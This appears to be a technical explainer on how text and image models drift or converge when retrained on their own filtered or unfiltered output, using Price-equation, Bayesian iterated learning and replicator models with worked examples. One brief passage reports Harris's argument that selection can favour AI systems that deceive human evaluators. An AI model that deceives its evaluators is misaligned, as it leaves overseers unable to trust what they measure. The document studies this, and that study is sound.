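| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 5% |
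| 2 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 41.7% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Long run | 100% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Filtering multiplies the ratio of passages with the word to passages without it by 1.5 each round, so the word's share approaches 100% unless it starts at 0%, in which case it stays there. Rewriting changes a share p to 0.05 + 0.93p each round. The share moves toward 5/(5 + 2), or 71.4%, where gains equal losses, and each round reduces the remaining gap by 7%.

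The results of selection and transformation are indistinguishable after one round of retraining but differ widely after ten. Mesoudi calls the shape of the curve an unreliable way to tell them apart. In Mesoudi's simulations, selection produced an S-shaped curve, slow at first and fastest in the middle, while transformation rose quickly from the start and then levelled off. But transformation also produces an S when its strength varies between individuals. Retraining can produce one without selection too, if the share of rewritten text in the corpus grows from round to round, because the effect of rewriting then starts small and speeds up.

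Both processes can also act at once. If the rewriting continues as in (b), but a filter keeps passages with the word only 0.8 times as often as the others, selection lowers the word's share by 1.8 points in the first round and transformation raises it by 4.4. The share therefore rises to 12.6% despite the filter, and it eventually settles at about 23%.

### Attractors and stable equilibria

The long-run values in these examples are all *stable equilibria*, states to which a process returns after a small disturbance. If the word's share had settled at 71.4% under rewriting, or at 100% under filtering, and somebody deleted the word from a few passages, its share would rise back to that value. Zero is also an equilibrium under filtering, but an unstable one, because a single surviving passage with the word is enough for its share to start rising.

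An attractor, by contrast, is a form that transformation favours. Under rewriting, the attractor is a passage with the word, because passages gain the word more readily than they lose it. The 71.4% equilibrium describes the population, not any individual passage. Filtering alone produces a stable equilibrium but no attractor, because it doesn't alter any passage. Adding the opposing filter to rewriting lowers the equilibrium from 71.4% to 23%, but the attractor is still a passage with the word.

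Transformation can produce a stable equilibrium even when it favours no form. Claidière and colleagues give the example of two political parties that each mostly win votes for themselves but also drive some voters to their rival. From any starting point, each party ends up with half the votes. If a rewriting model added and dropped a word at equal rates, the word would likewise end up in half the passages. Conversely, Buskell points out that transformation need not make variants cluster, since a learner may produce something very different from what it was shown. To identify an attractor, researchers therefore have to look at what happens to individual passages or change the conditions, because finding where a series of models settles is not enough.

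### Five tests

The worked example yields five questions whose answers depend on whether selection, attraction or *sampling drift* is acting alone. Sampling drift is random change that occurs because each generation learns from a finite sample.

| Test | Selection | Attraction | Sampling drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an absent form appear? | No | Yes, if transformation favours it | No |
| Do different starting texts end alike without filtering? | No, each keeps its own mix | Yes, if they share one attractor | Only by luck |
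| What moves the end state? | The filter | The model | Neither |
| What were the ancestors like? | They had the form and left more descendants | Many lacked the form | They had the form, but it gave them no advantage |
| Do repeated runs diverge at random? | No | No | Yes |

*Absent forms.* A developer can easily run this test by deleting every passage with the word and retraining. It is harder to make sure that the form is absent. A model that gives a form a probability of one in 10,000 will usually write 1,000 passages without it, and a filter may later pick out the first passage that has it. The developer should therefore check the model's probabilities as well as a sample of its output. Selection can also spread a new form that a random error produced only once. Attraction makes the stronger prediction that the form will keep appearing, in run after run, before any filter has acted.

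*Different starting texts.* Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021, *Culture without copying or selection*) simulated 100 items scattered over a square and repeatedly replaced with altered versions. When the alterations tended towards the centre, the items gathered there and stayed, although the simulation neither selected them nor copied them faithfully. When the alterations were small and random, the items' average position kept wandering, even when they were tiny. It settled only when the simulation also favoured items nearer the centre as sources for copying.

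In the rewriting example, two corpora that start at 0% and 100% are still 70 points apart after five generations and 48 points apart after ten. A short experiment could easily miss attraction of this strength. There may also be several attractors, as in Henrich and Boyd's Moon model, in which case different starting texts can converge on different attractors.

Low-temperature sampling changes how often a model uses a word without filtering any passages, so the change belongs to the transformation term. At a temperature of 0.6, a model that has learned to choose between two words 60% and 40% of the time chooses them 66% and 34% of the time, while an absent word stays absent. Because sampling favours whichever word is already ahead, models that start on opposite sides of 50% move further apart. Such a result rules out a single shared attractor without showing that a filter was at work.

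*Changing the filter or the model.* If the filter in (a) preferred passages without the word, the share would fall towards zero. If the rewriting model in (b) swapped its two rates, adding the word 2% of the time and dropping it 5% of the time, the share would settle at 28.6%. To separate the effects of the filter and the model, a developer has to change one and hold the other fixed. That can be hard when the same model writes and scores the passages, or when a classifier learned its standards from chatbot text. Mesoudi notes the same problem in people, whose taste for disgusting stories may influence both which stories they pick up and how they change them.

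In Harris's selectionist model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness as well as real ability, selection favours both. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tasks instead of human judgment. On an attractionist account, this change might help less, because the models would keep regenerating deception.

The output most likely to pass the filter doesn't always win, even when selection is strong. Harris reviews a biological result called "survival of the flattest", which experiments with viruses have confirmed. Organisms on a high but narrow peak of fitness can lose to organisms on a lower, broader one, because mutation keeps pushing offspring off the narrow peak. In Harris's formula with two traits, a peak of height 1 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a long-run growth factor of 0.38, while a peak of height 0.6 that is ten times as wide gives 0.54. By analogy,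 a serviceable phrase that still works when reworded may beat a brilliant one that any rewording spoils.

*Tracing ancestry.* When a model rewrites individual pages, the developer can easily tell (a) from (b) by keeping each page with its new version. Under (a), every passage with the word comes from a passage that had it. Under (b), 4.5 of the 14.3 points in the first round come from passages that lacked it. The pairs also show how far each item moves from its source. When Acerbi and colleagues started their items far from the favoured form, selection produced changes of a constant size, whereas attraction produced large changes that shrank as the items approached that form. Weak attraction can also look gradual, so a lack of large early changes does not rule it out.

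Ordinary training makes it hard to trace the ancestry of individual outputs, and so does conversation. If a user and a chatbot revise a paragraph together over ten turns, each influences the other, so neither one's version is simply the parent of the other's. Nettle argues that cultural fitness has no clear definition when influence runs both ways like this.

Violin makers changed the instrument's sound holes from circles in the 10th century to the modern f-shape in the 18th, which greatly improved the sound. Mesoudi describes an analysis that found the shape changed slowly enough for accidental manufacturing errors to supply all the variation, with makers copying the violins that sounded better. Two 19th-century designers who tried to improve the violin from scientific principles made worse ones. The corresponding check on a language model is to see whether its unfiltered outputs scatter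 evenly around the training average or lean to one side.

In a sample of 100 passages, the measured frequency of a word whose true frequency is 10% is typically off by about 3 percentage points, so a rise of 4.3 points could easily be luck. In a sample of 10,000, the typical error is 0.3 points. Repeating the whole run is a more direct check, because chance should raise the word's frequency in some runs and lower it in others, while a steady filter or rewriting habit should move it in the same direction each time.

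Varying the sample size may also help distinguish selection from attraction. In the simulations by Mesoudi and by Acerbi and colleagues, selection worked faster in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually good variant, but population size did not affect transformation. This holds for traits that vary by degree, such as length or politeness. Varying the sample size would not help much with a word that is either present or absent, because a larger sample contains no better version of it.

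### Why convergence favours neither theory

If several series of models, trained by different companies, all came to write in the same style, attraction and selection could explain it equally well.

Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five in the generation before. In the first version, singers preferred teachers with simple, predictable songs, so selection favoured simplicity. In the second, they chose teachers at random, so there was no selection, but they simplified what they learned. In the third, they preferred virtuosos with complex songs, so selection opposed simplicity, but they forgot so much that their own songs came out simpler. The songs became simpler at almost the same rate in all three versions.

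Separate populations can also converge through either selection or transformation. Mesoudi simulated three groups of ten people, who could hold an intuitive but useless belief or work their way up one of three increasingly effective traditions. For example, the useless belief could be bloodletting and the traditions three kinds of medicine that work. Under transformation alone, every group settled on the intuitive belief. Under selection alone, the groups typically perfected different traditions, but when a few people moved between groups, selection led all three groups to adopt the best one.

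Developers train language models on the outputs of one another's models, so a style that one company's filter favoured could have spread to the others. Companies may also apply similar filters independently. To attribute the convergence to attractors, researchers would need to keep the series of models separate, remove the filters, start each series from different texts and find that they still converge.

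## Mathematical models of retraining on unfiltered output

A mathematical analysis can easily leave out every filter and keep each series of models separate. If every passage a model writes enters the next training set exactly once, the selection term of the Price equation is zero. The text can still change, either by chance in what a model writes or through a consistent bias in how models learn or write.

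### Losing words by chance

Riis models the loop with *n-gram* generators, very simple programs that continue text. The three-word kind picks each next word in proportion to how often it followed the previous two words in the corpus. Riis fits such a program to a corpus, has it write a new corpus of the same length, fits it again to that new corpus, and repeats.

The first theorem begins with a program that ignores context and draws each of M words independently. If a word has frequency p in one corpus and p′ in the next, then

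E(p′) = p,  Var(p′) = p(1 − p)/M,  P(p′ = 0) = (1 − p)^M

The word's expected frequency stays the same, but its actual frequency varies, and the deviations accumulate because each round starts from the frequency the last one produced. The formula for p′ = 0 holds because each draw misses the word with probability 1 − p.

If a word has a frequency of 1 in 10,000, a corpus of 10,000 words will contain one copy of it on average, but the chance of getting none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one copy is also about 37%, and the chance of more than one is 26%, which keeps the average at one. A word with five expected copies has only a 0.7% chance of vanishing. The program cannot write a word that is missing from its corpus, so the loss is permanent.

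One word eventually fills the whole corpus. A word that fills k of the M places has a k/M chance of being that word, because its expected count stays at k while its final count must be 0 or M. Population geneticists use the same model, called Wright–Fisher, for genes that neither help nor harm their carriers.

Replacing only part of the corpus each round slows this down. If the program rewrites a quarter of the text, a word with a single copy has a 19% chance of vanishing in a round instead of 37%. The word is no more likely to survive in the long run, because the retained text comes from the same corpus, which keeps losing words. Keeping all the original human text in every round is a different case, which experiments have tested.

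Riis also ran the three-word program on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, which has about 55,000 distinct words. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47% of those words remained, but only 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did, because a sequence is usually much rarer than the words in it. Chance can also remove text that isn't worth keeping. When Riis planted unusual spellings in Jane Austen's text, they became rarer over the rounds, along with Austen's own rare words.

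With an infinitely large corpus, chance has no effect, and retraining does not pull texts toward any particular style. For an alphabet of two symbols and a program that looks back one symbol, Riis proves that a corpus reproduces itself whenever "01" is as common as "10". Those two counts differ by at most one in any text, so practically every long text qualifies, and different starting texts stay different.

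Sampling drift therefore seriously threatens rare forms, but it poorly explains a large change in a common one. Suppose 10% of a model's passages on some question take one side, and each new model learns from a million such passages. After ten rounds, chance typically moves that share by a tenth of a percentage point. If each model learns from only 100 passages on the question, the typical movement is about 9 points.

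### A bell curve that narrows

The same thing happens to traits that vary by degree, such as the length of an answer. Suppose the lengths follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². The next model sees M of them, x₁ to x_M, calculates their average x̄ and their variance s² = (1/M) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², and draws its own lengths from a bell curve with those values. The squared distances from the true mean split into two parts:

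Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + M(x̄ − μ)²

The left side has an expected value of Mσ². An average of M draws has variance σ²/M, so the last term has an expected value of σ². That leaves (M − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by M gives

E(s²) = (1 − 1/M)σ²

The sample looks slightly too narrow because its spread is measured from its own mean, x̄, which lies at its centre, whereas the mean μ of the distribution it was drawn from usually lies a little to one side. After t rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/M)^t σ². With M = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original.

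Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by M − 1 instead of M. The correction keeps the *average* variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, a factor of 1.5 followed by a factor of 0.5 leaves 75% of the original variance. Nearly every series of models still narrows to a single length, while a few series with enormous variance keep the average up.

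Meanwhile, the mean changes at random. Without the correction, each round adds a random step whose variance is 1/M of the remaining variance, and over all rounds these steps add up to a variance of σ². A series therefore typically ends about one original standard deviation from where it began, and is as likely to end above as below. Every series loses its variety, but no particular length is favoured, so this is model collapse without an attractor.

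### Adding fresh human data

Now let a share f of each training set be fresh human data, in which the word has frequency p₀. Its expected frequency in the next round is

E(p′) = f p₀ + (1 − f)p

With 10% fresh data, each round closes a tenth of the gap between the model's frequency and the human one, so about half the gap is gone after seven rounds. Lost words can also return. If a lost word has a human frequency of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 fresh words has a 10% chance of containing it. The bell curve also stops collapsing, and with 100 lengths a round, ten of them fresh on average, its variance settles at about 95% of the original.

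Blythe (2011) reviews how population genetics applies to language change in *Neutral Evolution* and describes the same contrast. If speakers only ever repeat forms they have heard, every form but one eventually dies out. If they sometimes produce a form other than the one they intended, several can coexist indefinitely. In retraining, fresh human data have much the same effect as these slips.

Two series of models that start from different texts will therefore both move towards the human frequencies, even if no model changes anything it learns. To find out whether models have attractors of their own, an experimenter has to leave out the fresh data.

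### Learners with a prior

An n-gram program has no expectations about text, but most learners do. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such expectations lead when each learner's output is the next one's lesson. Their learners are Bayesian. Each has a *prior* P(h), the probability it gives to a hypothesis h before seeing the data d, and revises it to a *posterior*:

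P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and experience in other subjects, so a prior need not be a conscious belief.

Suppose there are two kinds of author. Pizza authors use a pizza in 80% of their explanations of fractions and a ribbon in the rest, while ribbon authors do the reverse. Each learner reads one explanation, decides which kind of author wrote it, and then writes like that author. If the learner's prior probability that a pizza author wrote it is 60%, reading about a pizza raises that to 0.48/0.56, or 86%, and reading about a ribbon lowers it to 0.12/0.44, or 27%. The learner decides by sampling from this posterior, so after reading about a ribbon it still becomes a pizza author 27% of the time.

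| Learner | Chance of a pizza author if the first author preferred ribbons | Chance if the first author preferred pizzas |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 39.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 52.6% | 64.9% |
| 3 | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 60.6% |
| Long run | 60% | 60% |

Both chains arrive at the prior, and Griffiths and Kalish prove that this is no accident of the numbers:

1. Each learner sees only its predecessor's text, so its choice depends on the predecessor's hypothesis and on nothing earlier. Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain.
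2. Suppose that one learner's hypothesis happened to be a random draw from the prior. The probability of its writing the text d would then be Σ P(d | h)P(h), summed over all hypotheses, which is P(d).
3. The next learner adopts h with probability Σ P(h | d)P(d), summed over all texts. By Bayes' rule, each term equals P(d | h)P(h). The probabilities of all possible texts under h add up to 1, so the sum is P(h). A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there.
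4. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not cycle at a fixed interval, a finite Markov chain has only one such resting distribution and approaches it from any start. That distribution must be the prior.

This is attraction in the narrow sense. There is no selection, because every author has exactly one pupil, but 39% of the pupils of ribbon authors switch to pizzas, while only 26% of the pupils of pizza authors switch to ribbons. The same arithmetic applies to a rewriting model that adds a word more often than it drops it.

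Similarly, when people learned the relationship between two quantities from earlier participants' answers, the answers converged on the learners' biases (Kalish, 2007, *Iterated Learning*). *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes an experiment of this kind in which the first person saw points along a falling line. After people had redrawn the points from memory for nine rounds, the line was rising.

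The amount of data changes how fast the chain converges, but not where it ends up. Each round closes 65% of the gap to the prior with one explanation per learner, but only 5% with ten, because ten explanations usually make it obvious which kind of author wrote them.

### Learners who pick the likeliest hypothesis

A learner could also adopt whichever hypothesis has the highest posterior. In the example, the learner would become a pizza author after reading about a pizza and a ribbon author after reading about a ribbon. The chain then spends half its time on each, although the prior for the pizza author is 60%. It would do the same for any prior between 20% and 80%. Above 80%, reading about a single ribbon is not enough to outweigh the prior, so every learner becomes a pizza author.

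Ambiguous data give the prior more influence. If half of all explanations contain neither a pizza nor a ribbon, the learner relies on the prior whenever it reads one of these, and pizza authors make up 86% of the chain. A mild preference thus becomes a strong one, and the result is again the same for any prior between 50% and 80%. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that such chains generally favour hypotheses with a high prior, but that the outcome also depends on how noisy the data are and how much data each learner sees.

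It isn't obvious which kind of learner a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that training neural networks the usual way can be interpreted as a search for the most likely hypothesis. They also show that the result for samplers holds for learners who predict the next piece of data by weighing all hypotheses together, which is closer to how a language model writes.

### From Bayesian learners to language models

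Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the version in which learners pick the likeliest hypothesis to language models. In their first proposition, learners who share a prior end up certain of one hypothesis, which lies at a peak of that prior. In their second, a model that reads examples written by a copy of itself behaves as if it first picked the likeliest hypothesis and then wrote new examples from it.

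The first proposition is too strong as a general rule. The pizza and ribbon authors meet its conditions, but their chain never settles, because a pizza author writes about a ribbon one time in five and the next learner then infers a ribbon author. Griffiths and Kalish claim only that the chain concentrates roughly around hypotheses with a high prior.

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, models did become more certain. They gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku a puzzle in which some of five objects switch on a light. The model inferred a rule from examples and wrote new examples, which a fresh copy of the model then read. Over six rounds, uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero. The team then introduced a bias by renaming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. When the examples gave only weak evidence about the rule, the models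 became almost certain in five of six versions that the screen did not switch on the light. Strong evidence made the bias harder to amplify.

In another test, a model kept writing acronyms in response to its own earlier ones. Like many models trained on ordinary text, it increasingly chose acronyms that are common words. The share of common words rose to 94% when 4 of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, but only to 44% when 2 were, so the starting text still had some influence.

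But none of those tests changed the model's weights. For retraining, Ren and colleagues argue that any method that makes a predecessor's text more probable also favours the hypotheses that could have produced it. This gives the direction of the change but doesn't make the model a Bayesian learner. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, regard neural networks as far from ideal Bayesian learners. It is also less clear what a model's prior is. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) identifies it with the biases of the training method, such as preferences for frequent words and simple patterns.

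The proof also requires every learner to have the same prior and to start from scratch. A new commercial model often differs from the last one in size, design and training data. Developers may also continue training the old model, which then retains what it learned in earlier rounds. Chazelle and Wang remark that the experiment with the line fails for the same reason if one person plays all the parts.

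Their main result concerns a third assumption, that every learner sees the same amount of data. If the amount grows even slowly, a chain of samplers can forever preserve what the first learner knew. If the first learner reads about 70 explanations, the tenth 95 and the hundredth 120, then by their formula a chain that starts with a ribbon author has at least a 99% chance of still having one at any later point. The number of explanations a learner needs to read rises by only about 26 with each tenfold increase in the number of rounds.

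Training sets have generally grown faster than that, so on subjects with plenty of text, the theory gives little reason to expect models to revert to their priors within a few generations. Attraction should be strongest on subjects where the corpus contains little text or is ambiguous, as it was in the puzzle with weak evidence.

### When the algorithm itself moves the text

Even a learner that matches its training data perfectly can produce directional change if its method of *generating* output is slightly off. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove this for the programs behind most image generators. A diffusion model learns from data to which its developers have added increasing amounts of random noise. To make a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The calculation becomes unstable just before the end, so developers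 stop it at a small remaining noise level t₀. They call this *truncation*. (It is unrelated to top-p sampling, which cuts off unlikely words.)

Stopping early leaves a trace of noise in every output. If X is a number from the training data and Z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the model produces

e^(−t₀/2) X + √(1 − e^(−t₀)) Z

in place of X. The next model treats that noise as part of the data and adds its own. Khelifa and colleagues assume unlimited data and flawless learning, which rules out sampling drift, and show that the models still converge on a unique limit. With a share f of fresh data, the limit is a blend of data that have gone through one round of blurring, two rounds, three rounds and so on. Data with k + 1 rounds make up f(1 − f)^k of it.

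Suppose the data form two clusters centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and t₀ is 0.1, an exaggerated value. By the paper's formula, the clusters remain distinct for 15 rounds of blurring and then merge. With 10% fresh data, about a fifth of the limit is data blurred past that point. As the share of fresh data approaches zero, the limit approaches the bell curve of Z, whatever the original data were.

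When the bell curve was refitted, chance made every distribution narrower and left it in a random place. Here, distributions narrower than Z's get wider, wider ones get narrower, and all of them approach the same place. A known setting, t₀, causes this attraction. Khelifa and colleagues prove that the errors eventually stop compounding if developers bring t₀ closer to zero from round to round.

Real models also make learning errors. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), by the same three researchers, finds that when a fraction f of each round's training data is fresh, an error made m rounds ago shrinks to (1 − f)^(2m) of its original size. With 10% fresh data, an error from ten rounds back is still 12% of its original size, and with 50% it is about a millionth. But if every round adds errors of at least a certain size, the models never fully return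 to the real data.

Language models mostly write word by word and don't leave this kind of noise. The closest equivalent is a low sampling temperature, which favours whichever word is already more likely. At a temperature of 0.6, a word that starts at 60% against a single alternative rises to 66% in the first model's output, 76% in the second's and over 99% in the fifth's, even if each model learns its predecessor's frequencies exactly. This too is directional change without a filter, but with two attractors instead of one, as in the Moon model.

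### Chance and attraction in one chain

The losses in Riis's theorem and the narrowing of the bell curve result from sampling drift, since no form has an advantage and repeated runs produce different outcomes. The diffusion limit is a case of attraction. Griffiths and Kalish's chains involve both drift and attraction, because each learner sees only a random sample while the prior gives the changes a direction.

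A model by Reali and Griffiths, which Blythe describes, makes it possible to see the two at work. Each learner hears N words, n of which are variant A and the rest variant B. Its prior acts like γ imaginary examples of each variant, so it goes on to use A with frequency

(n + γ)/(N + 2γ)

With N = 98 and γ = 1, a learner who has never heard A will still use it 1% of the time, so absent forms reappear. On average, each learner also moves 2% of the way towards an even split. Near an even split, chance typically moves the frequency by 5 percentage points a round, which easily hides this pull.

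If γ is far below 1, say 0.01, the pull is much weaker still, and in the long run most chains use either A or B almost exclusively, with the choice between them due to chance. The chains gather at these extremes even though each learner adjusts towards the middle, so the extremes are not attractors in the narrow sense.

Zhu and Griffiths showed GPT-4 ten coin flips, asked it to estimate the coin's chance of landing heads (p), generated ten new flips from the estimate, and repeated this for 12 rounds in 100 chains. Most estimates ended near 0 or 1, which they interpret as GPT-4's prior about coins. But a program that only repeated the frequency it had just seen would also end up near 0 or 1 in most chains. With ten flips a round, chance alone would reduce the average of p(1 − p), a measure of how mixed the flips are, to 0.9^12, or 28%, of its starting value. Testing whether GPT-4 itself pushes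 estimates towards the extremes would require comparing each estimate with the ten flips that prompted it.

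## Mathematical models of retraining on filtered output

The image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures for each prompt, and users can request a higher-resolution version of any they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset of generated pictures, collected only the ones that users had enlarged, so the rejected pictures never reached models trained on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models retraining on outputs chosen in this way, and most later theory about filtered output builds on it.

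### Choosing one sample out of several

Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it. The model generates K samples, x₁ to x_K, and a user keeps sample k with probability

e^r(xₖ) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K))

Each output x has a weight w(x) = e^{r(x)}, and the user keeps one sample from a set with probability proportional to its weight. If one of four pictures has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, the user keeps that picture 40% of the time. The next model trains only on the kept samples, and Ferbach and colleagues assume that it reproduces their frequencies exactly.

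An output can occupy any of the K places, so its share p(x) in one generation gives a share in the next of

p′(x) = p(x) × E[K w(x) / (w(x) + w(x₂) + … + w(x_K))]

where E averages over the other K − 1 samples. If K is large, the average weight of the samples is close to w̄, the average over everything the model writes, and the formula becomes

p′(x) = p(x) w(x) / w̄

This is the *replicator equation* for separate generations, which biologists use to model competing types of organism. A variant's share grows if its weight is above average and shrinks if it is below. Subtracting p(x) from both sides gives the formula that Henrich and Boyd derived for the two camps in their Moon model. In the Price equation, all of the change is selection, because a perfect learner introduces no transformation.

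Suppose a model explains fractions with a ribbon, a pizza or a measuring cup, and users like the rarest of these best.

| Generation | Ribbon (weight 1) | Pizza (weight 1.5) | Measuring cup (weight 2) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.18 |
| 1 | 59.6% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 1.24 |
| 2 | 47.9% | 38.5% | 13.7% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 25.3% | 45.8% | 28.9% | 1.52 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 42.2% | 47.4% | 1.69 |
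| 10 | 1.1% | 21.7% | 77.2% | 1.88 |
| 20 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 1.99 |

The pizza's share rises for four generations and then falls, because the average weight has passed 1.5. Someone who extrapolated from those four generations would predict the wrong winner, even though the users' tastes and the filter stayed the same.

These figures assume that users choose from a very large number of samples. If they choose between two, the cup's share rises to only 6.3% in the first round, but the cup still wins in the end. When users choose from K samples, an output's share can grow at most K-fold in one round.

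### What survives

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average weight rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(w) / w_max

where Var(w) is the variance of the weights and w_max is the highest weight. With many samples, the Price equation gives the exact rise, Var(w)/w̄, if the trait z is the weight itself. In the table's first round that is 0.082/1.175, or 0.07. Selection therefore feeds on differences between outputs and uses them up. The variance falls to zero, and the model ends up writing only the outputs with the highest reward.

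If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they all remain, in the same ratio as in the first model's output. An output that the first model never produced never appears later, however much users would have liked it.

After t rounds with many samples, an output's share is proportional to p₀(x)e^(t·r(x)), where p₀(x) is its original share and r(x) is its reward. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the same formula results from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to score well on a reward fitted to people's choices, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model. Retraining for t rounds on curated output is equivalent to setting β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. When people post only their favourite outputs, they are in effect training the next model on their preferences.

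A filter can also favour a trait that nobody meant to reward. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When they rewarded images according to how probable a classifier thought it was that they showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When they instead rewarded the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class, the proportions of the ten classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. By the same logic, a filter for clear writing could spread a political opinion if the passages expressing it happened to be clearer.

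### Adding real data

If a share f of each training set consists of human text with frequencies p₀(x), the update becomes

p′(x) = f p₀(x) + (1 − f) p(x) w(x) / w̄

Real data prevent total collapse, but a small amount leaves most of the filter's effect in place. In the fractions example, if the human data have the same shares the model started with, the measuring cup settles at 76% when a tenth of the data are human and at 12% when half are. These end states don't depend on where the model starts, because each round multiplies the shares by the same table of positive numbers and rescales them to 100%. Repeating this always leads to the same final shares.

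Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the human data, but it applies only if curated output makes up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of samples per choice. With four samples per choice and 20% curated output, the model can't produce any output more than four times as often as it appears in the human data. In their second CIFAR-10 experiment, using real images for two thirds of the training data kept the classes roughly equal in size, while the average reward rose before levelling off.

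### When tastes follow the models

Users may come to like what they see most often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions, and build such changes into the theory. They describe each output by a list of features and users' taste by a list of the same length. The reward, r, is the match between the two. After every round, taste moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output. An output's weight is e^(τ·r), where τ sets how sharply users discriminate.

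With only two outputs, β = 1 and τ = 1, the reward for each output is its current share. If pizzas start at 55% and ribbons at 45%, the pizzas' weight is e^0.55 and the ribbons' is e^0.45. That raises the pizzas' share to 57%, which raises their reward, and over the next four rounds their share grows to 61%, 66%, 73% and 81%. It passes 99% in the ninth round. If ribbons had started at 55%, they would have won in the same way. An even split is also an equilibrium, but any disturbance gives one output a lead that then grows.

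Wei and colleagues prove that when models train only on curated output, any single output can eventually take over. An output with distinct features is guaranteed to do so if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' taste.

If the training data includes enough reference data, a fixed set of real examples, there is only one equilibrium. In the example, a round of filtering multiplies a small lead by about 1.5. If more than a third of the training data is reference data with equal numbers of pizzas and ribbons, each round shrinks the lead overall, and the split ends up even wherever it starts. If a tenth is reference data, there are still two possible outcomes, and the early leader settles at about 91.5%.

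The theorem's guarantee requires far more reference data than this. For τ = 1, it guarantees a single equilibrium only if synthetic data make up less than 0.3% of the training set. For τ = 5, the value in the team's experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments suggest that it is far stricter than it needs to be.

In those experiments, Wei and colleagues again used CIFAR-10. Users who initially liked only airplanes raised the share of airplanes from 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially liked only cats did the same for cats. When 90% of each training set was real data, the classes stayed nearly equal in share whatever users initially liked. When 50% was real, airplanes levelled off at about half of the output.

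These runs confirm the effect of the filter better than the effect of changing tastes. Users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so fixed tastes would probably have produced the same winners. When the team raised this rate to 30%, airplanes took over more slowly, because users who had just seen a mixture of classes preferred airplanes less strongly.

### More than one filter

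Text usually passes through several filters. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who selects training data and a public that then selects which outputs to share. If some outputs are favourites of both, only those survive, even if each side has other favourites it likes just as much. If no output is a favourite of both, the paper concludes that the developer, who filters first, determines which outputs can survive and the public chooses only among them. That conclusion is doubtful if both filters act in every round and choose from many samples, because the two filters' weights for an output then multiply, and the product is the same in either order.

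Filters that act side by side can instead preserve both groups' favourites. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models two groups, one of which is picked at random to make each choice. Suppose pizza lovers make 60% of the choices and ribbon lovers 40%, and each group gives its favourite twice the weight of the alternative. Pizzas then settle at 80%, whatever the starting mix, as long as it includes both. When ribbons are rare, pizza lovers have mostly pizzas to choose from anyway, but ribbon lovers still make 40% of the choices and pick ribbons nearly twice as often as they would at random. If each group gives its favourite ten times the weight, pizzas settle at 62%, close to pizza lovers' share of the choices.

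So collapse can be avoided without real data, but coexistence requires strong enough disagreement. With weights of two to one, ribbons die out if pizza lovers make more than two thirds of the choices. For a single filter, *Convergence and Stability Analysis* shows that training only on curated output is unstable under small changes in reward, and that adding reference data makes it stable.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) considers users with differing tastes, but two outputs that start out equally common are enough to show how a small difference in weights can determine the result. If their weights are equal, both outputs remain. If one weight is 1% higher, that output is about 100 times as common as the other after 463 rounds. Giving the 1% advantage to the other output reverses the result.

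### Convergence that looks like attraction

A filter can make retraining converge on the same result from different starting texts, even if the model has no such tendency of its own. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a verifier that only accepts or rejects each output. They prove that, for linear regression, retraining converges on the centre of the verifier's beliefs. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast retraining converges, but not the result.

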